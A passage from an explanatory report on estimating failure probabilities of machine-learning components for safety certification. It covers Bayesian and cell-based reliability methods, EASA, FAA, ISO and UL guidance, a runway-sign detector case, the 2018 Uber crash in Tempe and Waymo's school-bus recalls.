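These numbers are much lower than 15,000, partly because the Bayesian figure is the probability that the next sign goes unconfirmed, with the engineers' doubt averaged in, whereas the 95 per cent limit is a value that the true failure probability is unlikely to exceed. But most of the reduction in the last row comes from the engineers' confidence. A component that failed to confirm one sign in 100 would have a 69 per cent chance of passing 37 encounters, so the test would do little to correct engineers who were wrong to be 99 per cent confident.

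Saying that testing corrects the prior is therefore misleading unless the amount of testing is specified. Raising prior confidence from 50 to 90 per cent, or from 90 to 99 per cent, cuts the required number of tests by a factor of seven to ten, and Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that experts find it hard to state even one or two such probabilities. A cautious regulator could ask for the calculation at several levels of confidence. If the decision changes between them, the approval depends more on the engineers' confidence than on the test.

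For catastrophic conditions, even a strong prior is not enough. If assessors are 90 per cent confident that a system fails no more than once per billion hours, and it then runs for a million hours without a failure, the worst case is still about 4 failures per 100 million hours, or 40 times the limit. To get closer to the limit, they would have to reduce their doubt or support a claim about how bad the system could be if they are wrong, and they would be relying on judgement for this because they can't test it.

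### Building an estimate from small regions

The prior does not have to come straight from an expert's head. Dong and colleagues developed a reliability assessment model that estimates a classifier's failure probability from its behaviour around known examples, and they suggest it as a source of prior knowledge for later tests of the whole system. Dong and colleagues proceed in four steps:

1. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells. Each cell should be small enough that every input inside it has the same correct answer.
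2. They estimate how likely the next input is to fall in each cell, by smoothing out the data that they have collected from use.
3. They generate random inputs inside each cell and count how often the model gets them wrong.
4. They multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the results.

In symbols, the failure probability is

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

where Op with the index i is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and λ with the same index is the share of inputs there that the model gets wrong. This is the earlier sum over all pictures with neighbouring pictures grouped together. The grouping lets engineers learn something from the surroundings of each example as well as from the example itself. It matters because a network can recognise a sign in one picture and miss it after a tiny change.

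Dong and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial problem from Siemens Mobility, in which a model must assign one of two labels to points on a square. The closest points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so they chose cells with sides of 0.004, which gave a grid of 250 by 250, or 62,500 cells. The estimated failure probability was 0.004891, with an upper limit of 0.004899 at 97.5 per cent confidence.

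That limit looks too low. Dong and colleagues report a variance of 0.000004, which means a standard deviation of 0.002, and with that their formula gives a limit of about 0.0088. It gives the published limit only if the reported variance is actually a standard deviation.

The estimate is about a quarter of the model's 1.8 per cent error on ordinary test points. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the model's robustness to small changes, but the way they label cells may also contribute. Most cells contain no collected data and so have no recorded correct answer. For each of these cells, Dong and colleagues let the model classify random points and take the majority answer as correct. If the model gives the same wrong answer throughout a cell, the method records no error there.

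This would be a serious problem for the runway-sign detector if no labelled picture showed a faded sign at dusk and the detector never reported one. The majority vote would be "no sign", and the method would record no misses. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is strong if such regions exist, and suggest finding them by other means or paying people to label more examples. The method is therefore better at measuring instability around familiar pictures than at finding a kind of picture that the detector always gets wrong.

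### An underwater vehicle in a simulated tank

A camera picture has far too many possible values to cover with a grid. Dong and colleagues' main case study is an underwater vehicle that inspects equipment, and each of its pictures has 256 by 256 points in three colours, or 196,608 numbers. They trained a second network to compress each picture to 8 numbers, which they used to estimate how common each kind of picture was. They then tested the detector on small variations of randomly selected pictures and weighted each result by that estimate.

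Dong and colleagues ran the experiments only in a simulator, which they modelled on a real vehicle and a real tank in their laboratory. The simulated vehicle had to follow a route, recognise six objects (a pipe, a gas tank, a gas canister, an oil barrel, a floating ball and a docking cage), keep a safe distance from them and dock. They used hazard analysis and a fault tree to connect a wrong classification to dangerous events such as coming too close to an object.

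Dong and colleagues compared two versions of the detector, one trained normally and the other trained on deliberately disturbed pictures to make it less sensitive to small changes. The normal version did better on ordinary test pictures, with a mean average precision of 0.917 against 0.854. This score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. The difference was largest for the docking cage, at 0.911 against 0.715. Yet the assessment model gave the version trained on disturbed pictures the lower failure probability, because that version coped better with small variations. Dong and colleagues present these probabilities as curves that level off as they sample more pictures, and do not state a final figure to compare with a safety target.

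A second case, in which a real wheeled robot had to recognise five traffic signs, had the opposite result. Training on disturbed pictures reduced the detector's score from 0.988 to 0.801, and its score for one-way signs from 0.990 to 0.520. Dong and colleagues concluded that a loss of this size can make the detector less reliable overall. The two cases support weighing both ordinary accuracy and resistance to small changes, because neither alone was enough to show which detector was better.

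The method still needs a good deal of judgement. Engineers have to decide whether the collected data represents real use. Dong and colleagues admit this is often doubtful, because developers tend to collect equal numbers of every class. If the data does not represent real use, experts have to reweight it using experience with similar products. Engineers also have to accept that inputs within a cell are equally likely and that errors in the separate estimates are independent, which Dong and colleagues say is hard to justify in practice. For pictures, Dong and colleagues also assume that the only important uncertainty comes from sampling a limited number of regions, so mistakes in estimating how common a picture is do not widen the reported limits.

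The vehicle has no agreed safety target either. Dong and colleagues suggest comparing the vehicle with human divers and operators of remote-controlled vehicles, but data on how often those people make mistakes may not exist, so they urge the industry to start collecting it. They also leave to future work the detector's other tasks, such as locating objects and reporting them in time.

### Separate records for separate conditions

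A more recent proposal focuses less on tiny variations and more on conditions that engineers can name. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) criticise the common practice of giving a learned component one failure probability and updating it after every success or failure, because a camera system is more likely to fail in heavy rain than in clear weather. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain with low wind at night, and keep a separate record for each. If rain, wind and time of day each have two possible values, there are eight situations.

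The component can collect these records in "shadow mode", running during normal operation without influencing the system. Each situation has a stated guarantee, and the starting belief that it holds may come from design analysis, field data or expert judgement. Each new result changes only the records for situations in which it may have occurred. When it is uncertain whether it is raining, the system divides the result between the rainy and dry records in proportion to how likely each weather condition is.

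Herd and colleagues also record how much of a belief is supported by evidence. With two possible outcomes and their usual setting, the unsupported share after N observations is 2/(N + 2). If the starting belief gives failure and success equal probability and no failure has occurred, the expected failure probability is half that share, or 1/(N + 2).

Suppose the runway-sign component has confirmed every sign so far, 998 in ordinary light and 8 with a low sun. Treating these as a single record of 1,006 successes gives an expected failure probability of about 1 in 1,000. Keeping separate records gives 1 in 1,000 for ordinary light but 1 in 10 for a low sun. If 2 per cent of signs appear with a low sun, the total is about 3 in 1,000, and two thirds of it comes from the low-sun signs. The component may work well in low sun, but eight encounters are not much evidence, so the engineers should test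 that condition next.

Herd and colleagues tested the framework on artificial data and on a current object detector trained on road scenes, with detailed results for people. They compared it with a single pooled record and argue that it reveals local weaknesses and gaps in the data that are not visible in the pooled figure. In their scheme, each component has its own guarantees, which the safety case may combine with qualitative reasoning. They do not attempt a statistical model of a whole vehicle, which they consider fragile and hard to maintain. So far, they have applied the framework only to single components.

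Dividing the results by situation leaves fewer in each record. Ten conditions with two values each would produce 1,024 situations, many of them so rare that their estimates would depend mainly on the starting belief for years. Engineers can merge situations to get more data, but they must still assume that the failure probability stays roughly constant within each one. They also choose the conditions. If nobody includes the state of the paint, the record for dry daylight will combine results for freshly painted signs with results for faded ones.

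## What regulators and standards accept

Official documents contain parts of all three views, but no regulator or standards body has fully adopted any of them. Most of these documents are drafts, guidance or voluntary standards, so developers currently have more advice than rules. The most detailed advice comes from Europe.

### The European concept paper and its legal force

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft designs in the EU. In March 2024 it published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper sets objectives and, for many of them, lists "anticipated means of compliance", methods applicants could use to meet the objective. EASA does not consider the paper definitive guidance, and following it does not guarantee approval.

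Issue 02 covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that act alongside them (Level 2). The runway-sign system would probably be Level 1 if it only warns the crew. The version that brakes automatically would be Level 2 if the pilots can override it.

EASA can make the objectives mandatory for a particular project. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, a requirement that EASA adds when its normal rules do not cover a new feature. The agency wrote it after applicants proposed systems with neural networks, and attached it to the rules for small aeroplanes. It requires an applicant to show compliance with every applicable objective in the first edition of the concept paper, from December 2021.

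The condition refers to the objectives of the earlier edition, not its methods, so it does not make everything in Issue 02 binding. The safety assessment objective in Issue 02 is only to carry out an assessment and address whatever is specific to machine learning. The request for failure probabilities is in the means of compliance, so an applicant could propose another method and try to convince the agency that it is good enough.

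### A probability for each failure mode

Like the FAA, EASA does not ask engineers to quantify the reliability of software in conventional systems. It asks more of applicants with learned components, who should classify the component's failures, draw up their own list of possible failure modes, evaluate each one and explain how the system could detect it. For organisations that support air traffic control without directing aircraft, the agency specifically includes a failure mode and effects analysis.

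Applicants should also choose performance measures that give an "empirical" probability for each failure mode relevant to the safety assessment. If that assessment has to be quantitative, the estimates should be conservative. An empirical probability comes from counting errors, so this approach is much closer to Pai's view than to the Bayesian one. The agency's safety-assessment guidance does not provide for a starting probability supplied by experts.

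EASA suggests a procedure in nine steps for getting from test results to safety requirements. With Pai's figures for the runway-sign system, its main steps would look like this:

1. The engineers describe the detector's inputs and outputs and the conventional processing around it.
2. They list the failure modes, such as missing a sign that is in the picture.
3. They choose a measure and a limit, here a miss rate of at most 12.4 per cent of pictures.
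4. They measure the miss rate, which comes to 10 per cent.
5. They add a margin because the detector may do worse on new pictures. With a margin of 1.2 percentage points, the rate becomes 11.2 per cent.
6. They work out how post-processing changes the result. If misses are independent, the component fails to confirm about 1 sign in 10,000.
7. They look for conditions in which errors are concentrated, such as faded paint, and change the design or restrict its use.
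8. They derive the safety requirements.

The margin in the fifth step covers the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on the data used to develop it and its error on new data. Engineers can calculate an upper bound on the gap from the model's complexity, or estimate the gap using pictures kept out of training. The calculated bound tends to give very wide margins for large networks. If the margin is too wide to be useful, EASA suggests constraining the training further or changing the design of the system.

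EASA warns that these errors are averages, so even a very small gap would not show that the detector can find faded signs. Searching for conditions with many errors partly answers Khlaaf's criticism that a single rate hides the people or situations a model serves badly. The search works only if the data contains those conditions and someone has recorded them.

The overall standard of safety also requires judgement. EASA wants a system with a learned component to be at least as safe as an equivalent conventional system. For some tasks, such as recognising pedestrians in camera images, there may be no conventional system good enough to serve as a comparison.

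### Whether Europe treats models and software inconsistently

In August 2023, Pai accused EASA of inconsistency in its consultation draft. The contrast he objected to remains in the final edition, under which engineers do not quantify the reliability of software but should estimate a probability for each failure mode of a learned component.

EASA is more cautious than Pai's remark suggests. In a footnote citing the white paper by Delseny and colleagues, it acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation. It also allows that software can fail, and expects engineers to treat development errors as a possible common source of several failures and to limit their effects through the system's architecture.

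The contrast is hard to justify in theory. EASA bases it on the statistical nature and complexity of machine-learning models, but Pai's definition of a failure probability applies equally to conventional software.

A better practical reason for the difference is that developers can normally correct a software error once they find it, whereas a detector usually enters service with a measured miss rate. Leaving that rate out of the safety assessment would ignore a known risk. Pai was right that the agency has two standards, but the one for models at least requires applicants to account for known errors.

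### How the concept paper deals with causes

In the safety assessment, the classification of uncertainties comes closest to attribution. EASA calls uncertainty "epistemic" if it comes from missing knowledge, for example when the training data does not cover the whole operational design domain or the domain needs a better definition. It calls uncertainty "aleatory" if it comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, collection errors or noisy labels.

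Applicants reduce epistemic uncertainty through "learning assurance", planned and documented work on data, training and testing. They should minimise aleatory uncertainty as far as practical and allow for the rest in any calculation. The agency thus combines the first view's reliance on rigour with the second view's use of probability.

In the case of the faded sign at dusk, missing dusk pictures and a requirement that omitted faded signs would both be epistemic, while wrong labels would be aleatory. Conventional hardware analysis would still cover a memory fault, and a badly chosen threshold would probably fall under conventional software.

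It is doubtful that labelling errors should be classed as random noise if the labellers skipped every faded sign, because that mistake is consistent and they could remove it by labelling the signs again. An engineer who treated it as random noise might add a small margin to the miss rate and leave the mistake in place.

EASA expects applicants to collect data after approval on incidents and declining performance, with thresholds set in advance, so that engineers can look for root causes and take corrective action. It also suggests updating the original safety assessment with in-service data. This is the closest the agency comes to the Bayesian view, but it does not prescribe a formula for the update.

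### Limits on how critical a component may be

For now, EASA will not accept learned components that contain anything developed to assurance level A or B, the two most demanding. Its reasons are that there is little operational experience with the guidance and that some objectives for the highest levels still have no accepted method. It intends to revisit the limit.

Under Schumann's classification, the runway-sign assistant (level D) and the automatic braking version (level C) could be eligible, but the version that supplies an autonomous aircraft (level A or B) could not.

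The limit also reduces the effect of the request for a probability. The FAA requires no calculation for a minor condition, and the European rules for large aircraft are similar. Calculations are most important for hazardous and catastrophic conditions, but those normally require the assurance levels that the agency excludes. In the near term, the request is therefore most likely to matter for conditions rated major.

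### The rules that Europe has proposed

EASA began turning its guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It describes the NPA as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Applicants do not yet have to comply with the specifications because they are only proposed.

The proposal is a general framework for all aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, the agency explains that it would initially limit how critical AI systems may be and would not allow them to keep learning in service. Developers could retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a documented change. They would also have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records that investigators can use.

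The regulatory team at CAE, a training and simulation company, told Halldale that applicants would need a risk assessment covering both traditional failure modes and new hazards specific to AI. That leaves open how applicants should identify the new hazards and whether each needs a probability.

A second proposal is supposed to connect the framework to the existing rules for each part of aviation. EASA lists the affected rules, which include those for aircrew, air traffic controllers, aerodromes and ground handling. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that the second proposal was due in 2026. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities on 7–11 September 2026, EASA (2026) listed the first proposal among its recent work but did not mention a second, so the second had probably not appeared by then.

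EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and accepted comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. It also extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human may supervise remotely or be absent. In September the agency still described the draft as a proposed issue.

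### The joint aviation standard

The committees whose work prompted Pai's question have not yet published their standard, which will cover the development and assurance of aeronautical systems that use machine learning. It will be numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE International. Sources give different target dates. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, the working group's web page, lists ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting information, example applications and an analysis of reinforcement learning due by 30 June 2027.

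Until the standard appears, the industry has no agreed position on whether a model has a failure rate. In describing the working group's task, EUROCAE attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems, in contrast to other avionics software, but doesn't make clear whether this refers to the inputs or the model. If it means that the inputs are unpredictable, the committees could support a probability over those inputs. The description would be wrong for the fixed networks that regulators are most likely to approve first if it means that the model itself behaves randomly.

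Publication alone would not make the standard binding, because regulators would still have to recognise it as an acceptable way to meet their rules. EASA already plans to draw partly on the committees' work to complete its means of compliance.

### The American position

The FAA has not published an equivalent to the European request for the probability of each failure mode, but its general guidance on system safety still applies.

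In 2024 the FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance, which contains principles and plans rather than requirements. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The agency favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and working with industry standards. The roadmap does not cover how an applicant should enter a model's errors in a fault tree.

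An applicant with a learned component must therefore agree on a method with the FAA for each project. The FAA also sponsors research on more critical uses, including Paul and colleagues' study of a runway-alignment system at level A. That research goes beyond what the European agency will currently approve, but it is not FAA policy.

### Functional safety in other industries

Outside aviation, many industries start from IEC 61508, which likewise sets numerical targets for hardware and prescribes techniques for software. In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI. A technical report contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it.

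The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can handle Class I with existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but developers can identify the properties the technology needs and find methods to achieve them. No such set of methods is available for Class III. A separate scale describes how the AI is used, from direct control of a safety function to a use that cannot affect safety.

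The runway-sign detector would probably belong to Class II. Its developers can name and test for properties such as robustness to changes in light, although they cannot trace each part of the network to a requirement. The choice between Class II and Class III depends on someone's judgement of whether the available methods are sufficient. The report does not provide a failure rate that would decide this.

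Peter Ladkin, a specialist in the safety of computer-based systems, has objected that the report's description of an AI subsystem does not fit adaptive control. An adaptive controller keeps adjusting its own settings in response to the machine it controls. For example, it might change how strongly it moves an aircraft's control surfaces as the aircraft burns fuel and gets lighter.

The objection affects both failure modes and probabilities. A fixed sign detector's output depends on the current picture, so engineers can count errors over a set of pictures. An adaptive controller's response also depends on what it has adjusted to over the past minutes or hours. A correct response to one disturbance may leave it poorly adjusted for the next, so engineers would have to estimate the probability of whole sequences of events. The European proposal avoids this difficulty by excluding learning in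 service, but industries that already use adaptive control cannot do the same.

ISO and IEC plan to follow the report with a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Unlike the report, a specification can contain requirements, so its definition of an AI subsystem will matter more.

### Two documents for road vehicles

For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI inside a vehicle, and UL 4600, a standard from the American organisation UL, covers the safety of a whole autonomous product. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them mandatory, and both require a structured safety argument.

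Attribution is important in ISO/PAS 8800 because the standard builds on two older ones that cover different causes of failure. If a camera breaks, the failure comes under ISO 26262, which has numerical targets for random hardware failures. If the camera and computer work properly but the detector misses a pedestrian, the cause is a "functional insufficiency", which comes under ISO 21448. Developers then set and justify their own criteria for acceptable remaining risk, which can be numerical.

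UL 4600 relies less on classifying the cause of a failure. It lists many hazards and common mistakes for developers to consider in their safety case, which helps them look for failure modes but doesn't guarantee that they find them all. Instead of setting a maximum failure rate, it has developers choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show when a claim in the safety case is false. If the case assumes that a vehicle will rarely meet a pedestrian in dark clothes at night, the developers could count how often it does.

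ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 both allow a failure probability as evidence, but neither makes it sufficient on its own. Under ISO/PAS 8800, it can be part of the evidence that remaining errors are acceptable. Under UL 4600, it can support a claim, but assessors should also ask what would show that the claim is wrong.

### Who reviews the judgement

In aviation, the regulator makes the final decision. Before that, a European design organisation must have someone other than the author check its demonstrations of compliance. In the United States, the FAA can delegate some of its checks to authorised people at the manufacturer, who are less independent of the company than government staff.

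Regulators may not have the expertise to judge every argument about a neural network. EASA suggests questions for an aviation authority to raise in early discussions with applicants: what expertise, documents and test evidence the authority needs, what it can review directly, and what may need independent assessment. EASA does not specify how independent an outside assessor should be.

IEC 61508 requires the assessor to be more independent as the safety integrity level rises, from another person at level 1 to a separate organisation at level 4. ISO 26262 has a similar scale for road vehicles, and at its highest level the safety assessor must be independent of the department responsible for the product. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment in addition to the developer's own checks.

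These rules mainly concern whether the reviewer can disagree without pressure from the project. They are less useful for establishing whether the reviewer knows something the developers don't. An assessor from another company may be free to reject the runway-sign system but never consider that faded paint could make it fail.

| Body | Document | Status | Treatment of failure rates | Role left to judgement |
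|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | Concept Paper Issue 02 (2024) | Guidance, not definitive | A conservative probability for each failure mode when the assessment must be quantitative | Listing failure modes; choosing measures and margins |
| EASA | NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Performance indicators; no settled duty to state a failure rate | Identifying new hazards; judging the evidence |
| EUROCAE and SAE | ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | No published position | Undecided until publication |
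| FAA | System safety circular and AI roadmap (both 2024) | Accepted method for general system safety; plans for AI | Rates for hardware; no general method for models | Severity, crew response and adequacy of assurance |
| ISO and IEC | ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | Information only; successor planned | Sets no rate for models | Choosing the class, the required properties and the methods |
| ISO | ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Voluntary specification | Targets for hardware under ISO 26262; developers justify criteria for model errors | Attributing causes; deciding what remaining risk is acceptable |
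| UL | UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | No fixed pass rate; indicators test the claims | Completeness of the hazards; strength of the safety case |

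## Do experts find the failure modes that matter, and do they agree?

When engineers calculate risk from a list of failure modes, they add up the contribution of each, so a missing mode adds nothing to the estimate. For example, the developers of the runway-sign system might list rain, glare and distance as reasons for missed signs, and correctly calculate that these leave 1 sign in 10,000 unconfirmed, but not think of faded paint. If 1 sign in 200 is faded and the detector misses every faded sign, the component fails to confirm about 51 signs in 10,000. The estimate is too low by a factor of about 50, and more careful work on rain and glare would not improve it.

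A test of the whole component would count those misses even if nobody had listed them, provided that the test included faded signs and the engineers recognised a missing warning as a failure. But the people who draw up the list often choose the test conditions too, and then the same omission affects both the list and the test.

### Two analyses of the runway-sign warning

Dmitriev and colleagues offered their assessment of the system as an example to help the aviation community discuss certification and agree on a method. Pai published corrections to it the following year. The researchers knew each other's work well, and Dmitriev and Pai had presented a joint project of the aviation standards committees to the FAA in November 2024.

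They disagree mainly about how to classify a missed sign. According to Pai, the original assessment classified the detector's misses as loss of the warning, and the only malfunction it identified was a needless warning.

A loss means that equipment such as the camera or the flight warning system has stopped working. It usually stays out of service until someone repairs it, and a self-test can often detect the fault so that the crew know not to rely on the warning. When the detector misses a sign, every self-test passes, and the system may confirm the next sign a minute later. The probability of a loss depends on hours of operation and the time between inspections, while the probability of a missing warning depends on how many signs the aircraft encounters and what they look like.

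Pai therefore moved the misses to the malfunction branch of the fault tree, next to false confirmations. The two now share one allowance, because either makes the warning malfunction. He kept the original budgets for easy comparison. Because he assumed that nothing in the scene resembles a No Entry sign, he gave the whole allowance of 2 in 10,000 to missed signs. If engineers instead divided it equally between the two, the detector's permitted miss rate would fall from 12.4 to about 11.1 per cent.

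That is a small change, and both failures are rated minor. The distinction would matter more for an aircraft with no pilot. If a self-test shows that the detector is out of service, the aircraft can stop and wait for help, but nothing prompts it to stop when the detector misses a sign.

Pai also considers Dmitriev and colleagues' choice of probability distribution weakly justified. They used the Poisson distribution, which sets no maximum on the number of events and so gives a small probability even to 13 misses in 12 pictures. Pai used the binomial distribution, which allows at most 12, though he notes that Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledged it as more precise.

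With their threshold of five detections, they allowed a miss rate of 0.19 per picture. For an allowance of 2 in 10,000, the binomial formula gives a limit of about 0.17 and the usual Poisson calculation gives a stricter limit of about 0.13, so the choice of distribution does not by itself explain the 0.19. The binomial formula does give 0.19 for an allowance of 4 in 10,000, which is the budget before it is halved for two signs per flight. This may be a coincidence, but if it explains the 0.19, the important difference is in the budget.

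Either way, a detector at the higher limit would leave about twice the permitted number of signs unconfirmed. Both formulas assume that misses in successive pictures are independent, and this assumption can change the result by a factor of hundreds. Comparing the two papers would not reveal the problem, because the same assumption appears in both.

The list of failure modes also depends on the system's task. Pai's detector recognises only No Entry signs, so mistaking one for another sign is just a missed detection. *Runway Sign Classifier* covers several kinds of sign and includes the example of an aircraft crossing a holding position sign without the controller's approval. For that system, confusing two signs could produce the wrong instruction, so the list needs a separate entry for this error.

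### The death in Tempe

A fatal crash in 2018 shows how several omissions can combine. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a test vehicle struck a woman walking across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. The car was a modified Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and an operator was sitting in the driver's seat. The woman, Elaine Herzberg, was 49 and was pushing a bicycle. KPBS (2019) reported that she was crossing outside a crosswalk.

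The car carried radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a camera. Smart Cities Dive, which summarised the NTSB's findings, and *Blind Spot*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, give the following sequence:

1. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.
2. It changed its classification of her several times, with labels that included "vehicle" and "other".
3. At each change it reset its tracking, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path.
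4. With 1.5 seconds left, she was partly in the car's lane. The system treated her as stationary and planned to steer around her.
5. A moment later it identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned the plan.
6. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 40 miles per hour.
7. About a second after that, it alerted the operator that it had begun a controlled slowdown.

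The resets mattered because a system needs an object's position at several moments to predict its path. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 2.8 metres in two seconds, which is clear evidence that they are crossing the road. If the software discards the earlier positions whenever the label changes, it has only one position left and can't work out which way the person is moving.

A design assumption made this worse. According to Smart Cities Dive, the NTSB found that Uber had not programmed the car to react to jaywalkers, and the system did not predict that Herzberg would cross because she was not at a crosswalk. People jaywalk every day, so this was not an obscure condition.

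The braking design removed the last protection against a collision. KPBS reported that the system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, writes that Uber had disabled Volvo's automatic braking in favour of a system that did not brake until a fraction of a second before the collision. *Blind Spot* reports that Uber's developers had switched off emergency manoeuvres because these behaved erratically.

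At 40 miles per hour the car covers about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds. It could have stopped in that distance with gentle braking of 1.6 metres per second squared, so earlier recognition could have prevented the crash. Hard braking at 6 metres per second squared for 1.2 seconds, with no delay, would have slowed the car only to roughly 20 miles per hour, which might have made the crash less severe.

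### Whose failure was it?

Engineers can attribute the crash in at least three ways. The table assumes that a trained model assigned the labels.

| Attribution | Evidence | Possible remedy | Place in a risk calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned component | The label changed repeatedly | Train and test on people with bicycles, including at night | A rate of unstable labels, for those who accept such rates |
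| Surrounding software | It discarded earlier positions, made no provision for jaywalkers and could not brake hard | Keep the positions when the label changes; predict crossings anywhere; restore emergency braking | None under aviation's practice, which gives software mistakes no rate |
| Organisation | It relied on one operator and had no formal safety plan | Independent safety staff; a second operator; checks on attention | Usually outside the component's fault tree |

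The first two rows depend on where engineers draw the boundary of the learned component, as with the confirmation step in the runway-sign system. If they count tracking as part of the processing around the model, the resets belong to the learned component.

The changing labels and the resets were also dangerous mainly in combination. If the software had kept the old positions, it could have detected that she was crossing, whatever label it gave her. An analyst who examined only the classifier might have rated a changing label as tolerable, since the system still detected an obstacle. To see the danger, the analyst would have had to know what the tracking software did after each change. The prompt "unstable over time" in a failure analysis could have led someone to ask about this, but only if they traced the classifier's output into the tracking software.

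The organisational evidence is substantial. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the operator was watching a video on a mobile device and that, less than five months earlier, Uber had cut its crews from two people to one. Fortune (2019) reported that the testing unit had neither a standalone safety division nor a formal safety plan. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Ladkin notes that Uber's 40 test vehicles had been in 37 incidents, many of them collisions, in the previous 18 months.

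Those incidents, and the decision to switch off erratic braking, suggest that Uber needed more than a better ability to imagine failures. Its engineers already knew about some of the weaknesses and left the operator to compensate for them. A complete list of failure modes would have helped only if someone had been responsible for acting on it.

Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is the company's own claim about a crash it already understood, but it is some evidence that such failures are systematic, because engineers could find specific causes and change them.

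### Failures that emerged on public roads

Waymo's driverless taxis are a more recent case, and they were already in commercial service. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that an Atlanta television station broadcast video in September 2025 of one of the cars driving around a school bus. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the form that records the opening, attributes the investigation to media reports.

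Waymo filed a recall on 10 December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would set off again before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm. An engineer who had listed only "school bus not detected" would have missed this failure, because the cars had reacted to the bus but did not wait long enough.

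The recall report also mentions features that keep the cars out of the way of priority vehicles. If those features contributed, the failure came from two conflicting intended behaviours, each of which might have passed its own tests.

The affected software ran from the release of 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. That start date suggests an update introduced the defect. A single release can therefore make a complete list of failure modes incomplete.

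Correcting the defect may also have been harder than finding it. CBT News reported 19 cases in Texas since the start of the school year. The Austin school district said violations continued after software updates, with five in November and another on 1 December. Waymo had already recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles when the NTSB began investigating an incident of 12 January 2026, together with the earlier ones in Austin. The January incident could mean that the update was incomplete or that a similar failure has a second cause.

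Waymo said in its recall statement, quoted in Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*, that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That may be true, but an injury rate is a poor measure of this failure mode, because a car can illegally pass many stopped buses before a child steps out in front of it.

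Two later recalls involve other conditions that almost any engineer would list as difficult. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), from May, covers cars that may slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a faster road. In June, NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) acknowledged a recall of up to 3,871 vehicles. Waymo's engineers may well have listed floods and roadworks and still misjudged how the cars would respond, so naming a condition is only part of finding the failure mode.

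### What agreement between analysts is worth

When a second group makes its own list of failure modes, as in the safety argument for the sign detector, engineers can use the overlap to estimate how many modes both groups missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way: they mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. If the groups find n₁ and n₂ failure modes, with m in common, the estimated total is:

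$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1\,n_2}{m}$$

For example, if one group finds 20 failure modes, the other finds 24, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40. Together the groups have found 32, so about eight probably remain undiscovered.

The formula assumes that the groups work independently and that every mode is equally easy to find. Experts with similar training are likely to violate both assumptions. If a system has 20 obvious failure modes, each of which a group has a 90 per cent chance of finding, and 40 obscure ones, each with a 5 per cent chance, then each group finds about 20 modes, and about 16 of them appear on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 25, so the groups would conclude that they had missed perhaps one mode when they had missed about 36.

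If both groups ask the same language model for suggestions, their lists may become longer and more alike, which makes the estimate even less reliable. The effect of the missed modes also matters more than their number, since one missed mode can account for most of the risk.

The two runway-sign papers don't provide such a comparison, because Pai started from the earlier assessment. A proper study would give each analyst the same description of the system, have them work separately, and later check their lists against failures in operation. It would also need a rule for deciding when two entries describe the same mode. Under a coarse rule, "missing warning" and "loss of warning" might count as agreement, although Pai disagrees with Dmitriev and colleagues about precisely that distinction.

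Professional background affects which failures people notice. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), a paper from Microsoft, reports that software developers and lawyers often matched an unfamiliar machine-learning failure to a traditional attack, such as data theft. This was an informal observation, with no count of how often it happened. The paper separates failures that an attacker causes from unintentional ones, in which the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". People who think first of attackers may overlook the unintentional kind.

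### Forecasts from tests that lack a kind of input

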